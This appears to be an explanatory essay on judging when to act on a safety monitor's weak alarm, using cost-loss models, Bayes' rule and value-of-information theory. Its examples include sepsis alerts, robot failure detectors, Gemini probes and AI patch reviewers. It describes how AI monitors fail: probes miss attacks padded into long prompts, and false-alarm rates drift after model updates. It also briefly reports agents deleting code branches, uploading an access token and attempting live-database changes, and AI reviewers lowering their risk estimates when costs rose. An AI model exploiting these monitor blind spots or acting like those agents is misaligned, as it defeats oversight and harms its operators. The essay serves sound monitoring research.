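# Judging whether a safety monitor's weak signal is worth acting on when its reliability varies

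## What a monitor's alarm says, and why its reliability changes

A safety monitor is a procedure that reads the behaviour or internal state of a system and reports a score or raises an alarm about possible harm. Hospitals monitor patients' records, seismologists monitor fault lines, and AI companies monitor the models and software agents they deploy. Every monitor misses some dangers and sometimes goes off when nothing is wrong. How often it makes each error depends on circumstances, so an alarm that justified drastic action one month may be close to worthless the next. Judging whether to act on an alarm requires knowing the monitor's error rates under current circumstances and the harm acting could do.

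### Three monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. The classifiers are activation probes, small models whose input is the numbers (activations) that the large model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so a probe takes far less computation than a second language model doing the same job. The probe gives each prompt a single score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of answering as usual. The team wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, so when they chose the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

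A robot failure detector works in much the same way. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Throughout a task, the detector uses the network's internal features to update a score for how likely the task is to fail. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises a flag, and either the robot aborts or a human takes over. The threshold is based on the scores of earlier successful runs and set high enough that only a chosen share of successful runs should ever cross it.

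The Epic Sepsis Model scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a leading cause of death among US inpatients, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the model's second version across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

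### From an alarm to a probability

Two numbers describe a monitor's errors at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that it flags (medicine calls this sensitivity). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Someone looking at an alarm needs a different number, the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. To calculate it, they need both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

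For the sepsis model at Oregon Health & Science University, Wong and colleagues picked the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases there. At that threshold, it also flagged about 12% of patients without sepsis. About 6.4% of the patients they analysed developed sepsis. So out of 1,000 patients, 64 have sepsis and the model flags about 38 of them, along with about 112 of the 936 who don't. Roughly one alarm in four is therefore real, which is consistent with the 26% precision they measured.

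That calculation is Bayes' rule. With base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. The odds after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by $d/f$. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the reading is in a dangerous case than in a harmless one. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of danger unchanged, and a weak signal is a reading whose ratio is not far above 1.

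In Oregon the likelihood ratio of an alarm was about 60/12, or 5. At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, the threshold that detected the same 60% of sepsis cases produced false alarms on only about 4% of patients without sepsis. That gave a ratio near 15, three times Oregon's, so an alarm at MetroHealth was stronger evidence of sepsis. Yet only 20% of the alarms there were real, a smaller share than in Oregon, because only 1.8% of the patients had sepsis.

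A monitor's error rates also depend on what is counted. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any step. Counting each step separately gives a much lower false-alarm rate for the same monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will flag 40.1% of harmless tasks if it checks each task ten times and the checks are independent. Precision also depends on the unit counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic model's precision is 14.5% per hospital stay but around 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

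### Why the error rates move

A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate depend on its threshold, the system it monitors, and the mix of cases it is used on, though vendors and researchers often quote them as if they were fixed properties of the monitor. A condition, or regime, is a period or setting in which these rates stay roughly constant. Drift is a change over time in the mix of cases or in how the monitor's readings relate to danger.

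The most obvious cause is a change of inputs. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 9.98% of attacks in short prompts, but 87.88% when they placed the attacks in very long prompts padded with whole code repositories. The probe takes a weighted average over the words of the prompt, so a few harmful lines can have little effect on the result. It raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen nothing wrong. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts cut the misses to 1.34%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

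A monitor's reliability can also change when the system it monitors is updated, even if the cases stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model each probe was reading with a later release or a further-trained version, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. Across 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by half or more in one, and stayed within a factor of two in seven. In the worst case, an extreme among publicly available models, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator would not have seen the problem in the usual summary statistic, the AUROC, which moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. The AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance),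 so it depends only on how cases rank against each other. If an update adds the same amount to every score, many more harmless prompts can cross the fixed threshold without any change in the AUROC.

Scores can also become noisier. Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in false-alarm rate using only the average and spread of the harmless scores after the update. Their model came within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the 63 cases for which they had registered predictions. To see the effect of spread, suppose harmless and dangerous scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the threshold sits between the two averages so that the monitor catches 80% of dangerous cases and flags 2% of harmless ones. If both curves double in width while their averages and the threshold stay the same, more harmless scores land above the threshold and more dangerous ones fall below it. The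 false-alarm rate then rises to about 15%, the detection rate drops to about 66%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 40 to a little over 4.

A change in the base rate can raise or lower a monitor's precision even when both error rates stay the same. *SAFE* reports that robot models that succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks succeed at only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. If a hypothetical detector flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes, about 59% of its alarms are real when 15% of tasks fail, and about 91% are real when 55% fail. In practice the error rates will probably change too, because new tasks also bring new inputs. In simulation, the average AUROC of one version of the SAFE detector fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.78 on unfamiliar ones.

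The two effects are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert from the original Epic model each day rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks around the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained of too many. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so part of the rise may have reflected real danger. The study did not check whether the alerts were right, so it cannot show how large that part was.

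Finally, an alarm can be less reliable when its threshold was set elsewhere. The sepsis score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had already tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases, probably without knowing it. Schirmer and colleagues can mathematically guarantee a false-alarm rate, but the guarantee depends on the cases used to set the threshold coming from the same distribution as those in deployment.

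Thresholds miss their target false-alarm rates even when conditions change little. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for robot monitors to give 5% false alarms. A simple monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress had a rate of 7.25% for one robot model and 7.04% for another on fresh attempts at tasks of the same kind. A detector in the style of SAFE, tested on tasks held out of its training, averaged 26.5%. These are different monitors, so the gap is not purely an effect of new tasks. Gao aimed for 10% with monitors on an AI agent and got between 18.7% and 20.0%.

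An alarm threshold can become outdated even if nobody changes it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that the alert rates of three models at one hospital rose gradually over the years, while the AUROC and the incidence of disease stayed about the same. The alert rates probably rose because staff were recording more observations per patient. There was no such rise at a second hospital.

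### A running example

Suppose a company lets AI agents write and run code, with 10,000 runs a day, and 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, sometimes in mundane ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour that includes agents deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and attempting changes to a live database.

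A monitor watches every run and flags some of them. Pausing a flagged run and having someone review it costs 1 unit, and if the run is dangerous, the pause averts a loss of 200 units. Conditions are ordinary 80% of the time, and the monitor then detects 80% of dangerous runs and flags 2% of harmless ones. The other 20% of the time, something has changed, such as an update to the agent or an unfamiliar kind of work, and the monitor detects 50% of dangerous runs and flags 20% of harmless ones. The base rate is the same in both conditions, with 10 dangerous runs and 9,990 harmless ones in a full day. These runs divide into flagged and unflagged as follows.

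| | Ordinary conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs flagged | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless runs flagged | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 40 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a flagged run is dangerous | 3.9% | 0.25% |

In ordinary conditions the precision is 8 divided by 207.8, or 3.85%. In altered conditions it is 5 divided by 2,003, or 0.25%. Before any alarm, the chance that a run was dangerous was 0.1%. An alarm in ordinary conditions multiplies that chance by nearly 40, but one in altered conditions multiplies it by only 2.5, which makes it a weak signal.

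Even the better alarm is wrong about 25 times out of 26, but it can still be worth acting on because a dangerous run costs 200 times as much as a review. In altered conditions, reviewers face nearly ten times as many alarms a day, and about 399 in 400 are false. The two kinds of alarm look identical when they arrive, and each costs 1 unit to review. Reviewers have to decide which ones justify a pause.

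## Pricing the actions and working out what an alarm is worth

Meteorologists use a simple model, the cost-loss model, to decide when a warning justifies a precaution. A fruit grower who fears frost can protect the trees by spraying them with water. Spraying costs $C$ whether or not the frost comes. Doing nothing costs nothing on a mild night and $L$, the value of the lost crop, on a frosty one. If the probability of frost is $p$, spraying has an expected cost of $C$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$, so the grower should spray when

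$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This ratio is the threshold probability of danger, above which acting has the better expected result. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather agency NOAA, gives the same ratio as the best trigger for anyone using probability forecasts. The more someone stands to lose relative to the cost of protection, the smaller the chance of harm that justifies acting.

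For the company with the coding agents, $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 200, so the threshold probability is 0.5%. In ordinary conditions a flagged run has a 3.85% chance of being dangerous, so pausing it is clearly worthwhile. In altered conditions the chance is 0.25%, half the threshold, so the company does better to let the run continue.

The division is trivial, but the two numbers in it are often hard to estimate. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) describes a study of one airline's choice, at one airport, of whether to load extra fuel in case bad weather forces a flight to divert. The cost of acting includes the fuel, the additional fuel burned to carry it, and the payload it displaces. The loss is a diversion en route. The study left out the possibility that a plane without spare fuel attempts a landing in bad weather and fails. Such an omission matters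 a lot for a safety monitor, because rare catastrophes may make up most of $L$.

### How strong an alarm has to be

The cost-loss rule can also be written as a minimum strength for the alarm. In odds form, the company should act when the odds of danger exceed $C/(L-C)$. Since an alarm multiplies the base-rate odds, $b/(1-b)$, by its likelihood ratio, $d/f$, it justifies acting when

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{C}{L-C}\times\frac{1-b}{b}$$

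With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is $(1/199)\times 999$, or about 5. The ordinary alarm's ratio of 40 is well above this, but the altered alarm's ratio of 2.5 is only about half of it.

The required ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are. If 1 run in 10,000 were dangerous, an alarm would need a ratio of about 50, which the monitor doesn't reach even in ordinary conditions. If 1 run in 100 were dangerous, the required ratio would be below 1, so pausing every run would be better than pausing none. The monitor could still be useful for identifying runs to leave alone. In ordinary conditions, an unflagged run would have only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the company should pause only flagged runs. In altered conditions, that chance would be about 0.6%, which is above the threshold, so the company should pause every run.

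The required ratio also implies a maximum false-alarm rate. A monitor that detects half of dangerous runs is worth acting on only if it flags less than about 10% of harmless ones. The altered monitor flags 20% of harmless runs, so no detection rate would make it worth acting on. Even if it caught all ten dangerous runs in a day, the pauses would cause 2,008 units of loss and prevent 2,000. A robot whose false alarms trigger needless resets has a similar break-even rate.

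### The value of acting on alarms

In a full day of ordinary conditions, pausing every flagged run costs about 208 units and averts a loss of 1,600 (8 dangerous runs at 200 each), for a net gain of 1,392. In a full day of altered conditions, it costs 2,003 units and averts a loss of only 1,000, so the company ends up 1,003 units worse off than if it had switched the monitor off.

Both figures compare obeying the monitor with never pausing a run. Decision value is the improvement over the best policy that ignores the monitor, and here that policy is never pausing, because pausing every run would cost 10,000 units to avert a loss of 2,000. According to the guide to the cost-loss model from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, someone who knows only the base rate would either always act or never act, whichever is cheaper.

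Choosing the wrong baseline can make a harmful monitor look excellent. Suppose 2% of runs were dangerous, or 200 a day, and the altered error rates still applied. Never pausing would cost 40,000 units a day. Obeying the monitor would cost about 22,060, mostly from the 100 dangerous runs it misses. A vendor could truthfully claim that the monitor saves almost 18,000 units a day compared with never pausing. But pausing every run would cost only 10,000 units a day, about 12,000 less than obeying the monitor.

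Forecasters often rescale decision value so that 0 is the best policy without the forecast and 1 is a perfect forecast. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives a formula for this. Writing $\alpha$ for $C/L$,

$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha,b) - f\alpha(1-b) + d\,b(1-\alpha) - b}{\min(\alpha,b) - \alpha b}$$

*Predictability and economic value* points out that $V$ depends on two separate measures of the forecast's quality, here $d$ and $f$, so no single score can determine it. A perfect monitor would be worth 1,990 units a day to the company (2,000 in averted losses, minus 10 for ten reviews). The ordinary monitor is worth 0.70 of that, and the altered one −0.50.

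For given error rates, $V$ is highest when $C/L$ equals the base rate, where it equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. At that ratio, a decision-maker is indifferent between always acting and never acting, so any evidence helps. The altered monitor would reach its peak of 0.30 for a company that stood to lose 1,000 units instead of 200.

Medical researchers have a way of showing this dependence on the stakes in one graph. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as decision curve analysis, for judging models that predict disease. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer is treating one cancer found as worth nine unnecessary biopsies. In general, a threshold probability $p_t$ implies that one false alarm does $p_t/(1-p_t)$ times as much harm as one true alarm does good. This exchange rate gives the net benefit of a policy,

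$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases. The analyst plots net benefit against the threshold probability for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one (always zero). The model is worth using wherever its curve is the highest of the three.

The table below does this for the coding agents at five threshold probabilities, each corresponding to a different loss from a dangerous run. Net benefit is the number of dangerous runs caught per 10,000 runs, minus a penalty for false alarms.

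| Threshold probability | Loss averted (units) | Pause every run | Pause flagged runs, ordinary conditions | Pause flagged runs, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2% | 500 | −10.0 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 200 | −40.2 | 7.0 | −5.0 |
| 2% | 50 | −193.9 | 3.9 | −35.8 |
| 5% | 20 | −515.8 | −2.5 | −100.2 |

At the company's threshold of 0.5%, the ordinary monitor is as good as one that catches about 7 dangerous runs a day and never raises a false alarm. Each dangerous run caught brings a net gain of 199 units, so the daily total is again 1,392 units.

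In the altered column, obeying the alarm is the best policy at a loss of 500 units. At 2,000 units, obeying it still has a positive net benefit, but pausing every run is better, because a run that the altered monitor doesn't flag still has about a 0.06% chance of being dangerous, which is now above the threshold. Obeying the altered monitor is the best policy only when the loss is between about 401 and 1,599 units. For the ordinary monitor, the range is 26 to about 4,900.

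Real forecasts are also worth following only within a range of cost-loss ratios. *Decisions decisions* compares a single high-resolution weather forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. Users with very high or very low ratios would have done better following the base rate than the single forecast. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast at every ratio and was useful to a much wider range of users.

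### When a weak signal is worth nothing

A signal has value only if some reading would change what its user does. In altered conditions, the chance of danger is 0.25% after an alarm and about 0.06% after silence. Both are below 0.5%, so the company should let the run continue either way. At these prices the monitor's readings are worth nothing, even though they carry information about danger that a significance test would confirm with enough runs.

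Improving a weak monitor may not help at first. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of harmless runs, and engineers gradually raise its detection rate from 10%, where an alarm carries no information. Until the rate reaches about 50%, the improvements add no value, because an alarm is still too weak as evidence to justify a pause. After that, each additional percentage point is worth about 20 units a day.

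Radner and Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and examine what it needs. An index $\theta$ measures the amount of information, with $\theta = 0$ meaning none, and $V(\theta)$ is the best expected utility that a decision-maker can achieve with that amount. There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many possible signals. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

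- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly (differentiably) as $\theta$ rises from zero.
- The decision-maker has an optimal plan that changes continuously as $\theta$ rises from zero, and at zero it prescribes the same action whatever the signal.

Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information at $\theta = 0$ is zero. A little information slightly shifts the probabilities of the signals, but this makes almost no difference because the decision-maker takes nearly the same action after every signal. It also slightly shifts the action, but the original action was already the best available, and small moves away from an optimum barely change the expected payoff. The gain is therefore the product of two small changes.

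The theorem covers more than yes-or-no actions. Suppose someone has to estimate a quantity, the loss is the square of the error, and the signal has a correlation $\theta$ with that quantity (both normally distributed). The best estimate using the signal then reduces the expected loss by a fraction $\theta^2$, so a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 1%. If even the first unit of information costs something, it makes sense to buy either a substantial amount or none.

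The assumptions fail in some cases that matter for monitors, such as when the company is indifferent between two actions. If its base rate were exactly 0.5%, pausing and not pausing would have the same expected loss, so even slight evidence from the monitor would be worth acting on. A monitor whose detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by one percentage point would then be worth about 100 units a day. Chade and Schlee give an example with the same structure, in which the optimal action changes abruptly as soon as there is any evidence.

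Another exception is a signal that is rare but conclusive. Suppose a monitor catches only 1% of dangerous runs and never flags a harmless one. It provides very little information by most measures because it almost never raises an alarm, but every alarm is correct, and the monitor is worth about 20 units a day at the original base rate. Doubling its detection rate to 2% would double its value. In the theorem's terms, a tiny increase in $\theta$ produces a large change in belief whenever the signal appears.

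How $\theta$ measures information also matters. Several economists who study the demand for information measure it by the number of independent noisy observations, and in their models the first observations have positive marginal value. Chade and Schlee show that this doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. In one of their examples with normally distributed observations, each additional observation is worth more than the last. They conclude that their conditions for a zero marginal value are strong, but that increasing returns somewhere in the range are hard to rule out.

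De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition that depends only on how the signals change with $\theta$. When it holds, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) gets the opposite result by letting the decision-maker choose the form of the signal. He measures the amount of information by how far the signal moves beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy (a measure of uncertainty). Many different signals contain the same amount. If the decision-maker always gets the one best suited to the decision, the first small amount has positive value and each further amount adds no more value than the one before. If an adversary picks the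 least useful one, small amounts are worth nothing from almost any starting belief.

A company can use this when it sets an alarm threshold, because the threshold determines whether it gets many weak alarms or fewer, stronger ones. Suppose the altered monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless runs and one for dangerous runs. The old threshold produces many weak alarms, and obeying them loses 1,003 units a day. If the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only about 1% of harmless runs, it catches only about 7% of dangerous ones, but the likelihood ratio of an alarm rises to about 7 and obeying it produces a small gain of about 37 units a day. This result depends on the tails of the two curves, where the company would have little data, so it would need to check the rare high scores directly.

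### Free information and fixed rules

It may seem odd that a monitor can be worth less than nothing, since anyone can ignore an alarm. I. J. Good proved in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. Let $y$ be a reading, $a$ an action and $u$ the resulting utility. Then

$$\sum_y P(y)\max_a E[u(a)\mid y] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y P(y)\,E[u(a)\mid y] \;=\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

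The left side describes a decision-maker who chooses the best action after seeing the reading, and the right side describes one who commits to an action in advance. Someone who sees the reading can still take the action they would have taken without it, so they cannot expect to do worse. They expect to do strictly better if any reading with a nonzero chance of appearing would make a different action better.

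The company's loss of 1,003 units doesn't contradict this, because "pause every flagged run" is a fixed rule that doesn't choose the action with the highest expected value. Good's decision-maker would look at an altered alarm, calculate a 0.25% chance of danger and let the run continue, so the alarm would have a decision value of zero. The loss came from the commitment to pause regardless of that probability. Any organisation that connects an alarm directly to an automatic response has made the same kind of commitment, so the theorem doesn't protect it.

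A company that does calculate can still lose if its inputs are wrong, because the expectations in Good's proof are based on the decision-maker's own probabilities. If the company believes that conditions are ordinary when they have changed, it will put the chance of danger at 3.85%, pause every flagged run and expect to gain 1,392 units a day while actually losing 1,003. Good also assumes that looking is free, but a monitor needs computing power and someone to maintain it.

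### More accurate monitors that are worth less

Good's theorem compares having a monitor with not having one. Two monitors can be compared using an ordering of information sources that David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell proved that when this holds, the first source is worth at least as much to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever their utilities and base rate. He also proved the converse, that if every such person would do at least as well with the first source, the second can be reproduced from it in this way.

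The coding monitor in ordinary conditions beats the same monitor in altered conditions in this sense. An engineer could imitate the altered monitor by passing on a random 58% of the ordinary monitor's alarms and flagging a random 19% of the runs it left unflagged. This would detect 50% of dangerous runs and flag 20% of harmless ones. Since adding noise to the ordinary monitor's output is enough to reproduce the altered monitor's performance, nobody who uses the readings well could prefer the altered one.

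Most pairs of monitors have no such ranking. For example, one monitor might detect 60% of dangerous runs and flag 1% of harmless ones, while another detects 90% and flags 10%. The second has the higher AUROC, 0.90 against about 0.80, but the first is worth more to the company, 1,094 units a day against 792. If a dangerous run cost 1,000 units instead of 200, the second would be worth more, about 8,000 units a day against about 5,900. Choosing by AUROC would pick the second monitor in both cases, which is the wrong choice when a dangerous run costs 200 units.

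Murphy and Ehrendorfer analysed this problem for weather forecasts in 1987. Doswell and Brooks explain their argument that no single score captures every aspect of accuracy, so a forecast can improve on the chosen score while becoming less valuable to a user who depends on another aspect. For instance, a forecaster can raise the detection rate just by predicting the event more often, but the extra false alarms will hurt a user who loses money on each one. Doswell and Brooks still think it unlikely that most users would benefit if forecasts became less accurate by any reasonable measure.

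They also describe a forecaster who is always wrong, predicting rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one. In Blackwell's terms, this forecaster is as informative as a perfect one, because an intelligent user would prepare for the opposite of each forecast and do very well. A user who always obeyed the forecast would do terribly.

Murphy returned to the subject in a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, where he wrote that value may not rise steadily with quality unless quality's many aspects are taken into account. Blackwell's ordering makes this point precise, since a monitor that is better in his sense cannot be worth less to someone who uses it well. The reversals, in which a monitor that scores better is worth less, arise when a single number replaces that comparison. The same issue arises outside meteorology. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity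 markets* (2025) notes that power companies often buy forecasts they cannot alter, for departments with different costs, and have to pick the most useful one by some metric.

Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, is a poor guide when danger is rare. The ordinary monitor misclassifies about 202 of 10,000 runs, so it is 98% accurate. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate but useless, because it would miss every dangerous run.

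### Cheaper responses

So far the company has had two options, to pause a run or to leave it alone. When an alarm is too weak to justify a pause, a cheaper action may still be worthwhile. If an action costs $c$ and averts a share $e$ of the loss, its threshold probability is

$$\frac{c}{eL}$$

Suppose the company can cut a flagged run's access to live databases and shared code but let the rest of its work continue. This costs 0.2 units, for the occasional task that needed the access, and averts half the loss. The threshold is then $0.2/100$, or 0.2%, and the required likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2. The alarm's ratio in altered conditions is 2.5, just above that requirement. Restricting every flagged run for a day in those conditions costs about 401 units and averts 500, for a net gain of about 99, whereas pausing the same runs produced a net loss of 1,003.

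Adding this option also raises the chance of danger needed to justify a pause from 0.5% to 0.8%, because a pause costs 0.8 units more than a restriction and averts 100 units more of the loss. The company should leave runs alone below 0.2%, restrict them between 0.2% and 0.8%, and pause them above 0.8%. Ordinary alarms, with a 3.85% chance of danger, still justify a pause.

Applying a restriction after an alarm in altered conditions is only narrowly worthwhile. It would roughly break even if the restriction averted 40% of the loss instead of half. If the restriction became so cheap that its threshold fell below about 0.06%, which is the chance that an unflagged run in altered conditions is dangerous, the company should apply it to every run in those conditions and would not need a monitor to trigger it.

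Another low-cost response is to gather more evidence. Suppose a second automated check costs 0.1 units per run, detects 80% of dangerous runs and flags 10% of harmless ones. Applied to the 2,003 runs that the altered monitor flags in a day, it costs about 200 units and picks out 4 dangerous runs and about 200 harmless ones. Pausing only those runs costs another 204 units and averts losses of 800, for a net gain of about 396. This is four times the gain from restricting access, but it assumes that the two checks make errors independently. If whatever altered the first monitor also affects the second, both will wrongly flag many of the same harmless runs. The calculation also assumes that the second result arrives before the harm does. Weather forecasters have extended the cost-loss model to cover this choice between acting now and waiting for a better forecast, when waiting may make protection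 more expensive.

### Keeping the probability apart from the costs

The cost-loss rule needs a probability that depends only on the evidence. A higher $L$ should lower the threshold without changing $p$. That separation may be harder to maintain now that developers ask language models to judge a risk and decide what to do about it in a single answer. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability stays the same when the costs change.

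They took 360 issues from public Python repositories and found two AI-written patches for each, one that had passed an automated set of tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, saw the issue, the patch and some surrounding code. In the main comparison they also saw a card reading WARNING or CLEAR, based on the score of a separate monitor model. Each reviewer gave a probability that the patch would fail and a decision to accept or reject it. The team then asked again about the same patch with the same card, changing only two lines of the prompt. In one version, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one each cost 1. In the other, accepting a bad patch cost 10. The prompt also stated the correct threshold for rejecting, 50% in the first version and about 9.1% in the second. (That is 1/11 rather than 1/10 because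 rejecting a bad patch costs nothing here, whereas a pause costs $C$ even when the run is dangerous.)

Changing the costs moved the reported probabilities by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. These figures overstate the effect, because the reviewers' answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Subtracting that variation leaves 6.8 points for Mistral, 4.9 for GPT, 3.8 for Grok and 2.0 for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's remainder could be due to chance.

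The effect on decisions was much larger. Every issue had one good patch and one bad one, so a reviewer who rejected everything would lose 1 per issue. At the higher cost, the reviewers' own decisions lost 1.37 (Grok), 2.48 (Mistral), 2.55 (DeepSeek) and 3.74 (GPT). Three of the four mostly followed the stated threshold, so the problem was largely their probabilities. To isolate it, Kudum and colleagues applied the 9.1% threshold in code to the probabilities the same reviewers had given under equal costs, which reduced the losses to between 1.00 and 1.13. Three of the four reviewers had, on average, reported lower risks when bad patches became more expensive, which is the dangerous direction. Mistral gave exactly the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where the card read CLEAR, and in none of 80 matched cases without that number. The experiment doesn't show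 whether Mistral was copying the number, anchoring on it, or choosing an action first and then a probability to match.

GPT gave the most accurate probabilities of the four when the prompt didn't mention costs, but made the most expensive decisions when it did, so ranking them by accuracy alone would not have shown which made the best decisions.

The team also built a version with the steps separated. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing the penalties for wrong decisions, and code combined that estimate with the monitor's score and applied the threshold. With equal penalties, this version lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. Its average loss was 0.07 lower than with the same reviewers' estimates alone. Separating the steps removed the self-inflicted losses, but at ten to one the evidence was still too weak to justify approving any patch,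 so this version rejected them all and lost exactly 1.

On the test patches, the monitor's card read WARNING for 54.5% of bad patches and 35% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.6 for WARNING and 0.7 for CLEAR. When half the patches are bad and both kinds of error are equally serious, the base rate is exactly at the threshold, so even weak evidence is useful. Following the card alone would then lose about 0.81 per issue instead of 1. When accepting a bad patch is ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, the chance of failure must be below 9.1% to justify accepting. A CLEAR card lowers that chance only from 50% to 41%, so accepting patches because of it would lose about 4.9 per issue.

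But the researchers chose the patches so that half would be bad, and real projects will have other rates. If only 10% were bad and the card's error rates stayed the same, a CLEAR card would lower the chance of failure to about 7%, below the threshold, while a WARNING would raise it to about 15%. Per 1,000 patches, the total loss would be 900 from rejecting everything and about 770 from following the card, so the card would be worth using even at ten to one.

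## Why statistical significance does not settle whether to act

Researchers who claim that a monitor works usually support the claim with a significance test rather than a decision value. They assume that the signal is unrelated to danger, then calculate the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if that assumption were true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

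Whether the company with the coding agents should pause flagged runs depends on the base rate of dangerous runs and on how much it would lose from a pause or from a dangerous run. None of these affects the p-value, which depends on the strength of the alarm and the number of runs in the test.

### A significant signal that loses money

Suppose the company tests its monitor in altered conditions on 100 dangerous runs and 1,000 harmless ones. The monitor flags 50% of the dangerous runs and 20% of the harmless ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing a limited number of runs, is

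$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}+\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{1000}}\approx 0.052$$

The difference is therefore about 5.8 standard errors from zero. If the monitor's flags were unrelated to danger, a difference this large would occur less than once in ten million tests. Yet pausing every flagged run in these conditions loses the company 1,003 units a day.

The test shows that the alarm's likelihood ratio is above 1, but at the company's prices the ratio has to be above about 5 to justify a pause. The same data give an estimated ratio of 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.2. On the logarithmic scale normally used for ratios, 5 is almost six standard errors above the estimate. So the data show that the alarm is too weak to justify a pause about as conclusively as they show that it carries some information.

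A bigger test would make the result more significant without making the alarm any more useful. If a monitor flagged 21% of 10,000 dangerous runs and 20% of 100,000 harmless ones, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the alarms would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

The company could also reach the opposite decision from the same test result. If 3 runs in 1,000 were dangerous instead of 1, the required ratio would fall to about 1.7, and pausing flagged runs would gain about 990 units a day.

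### A non-significant signal that may be worth acting on

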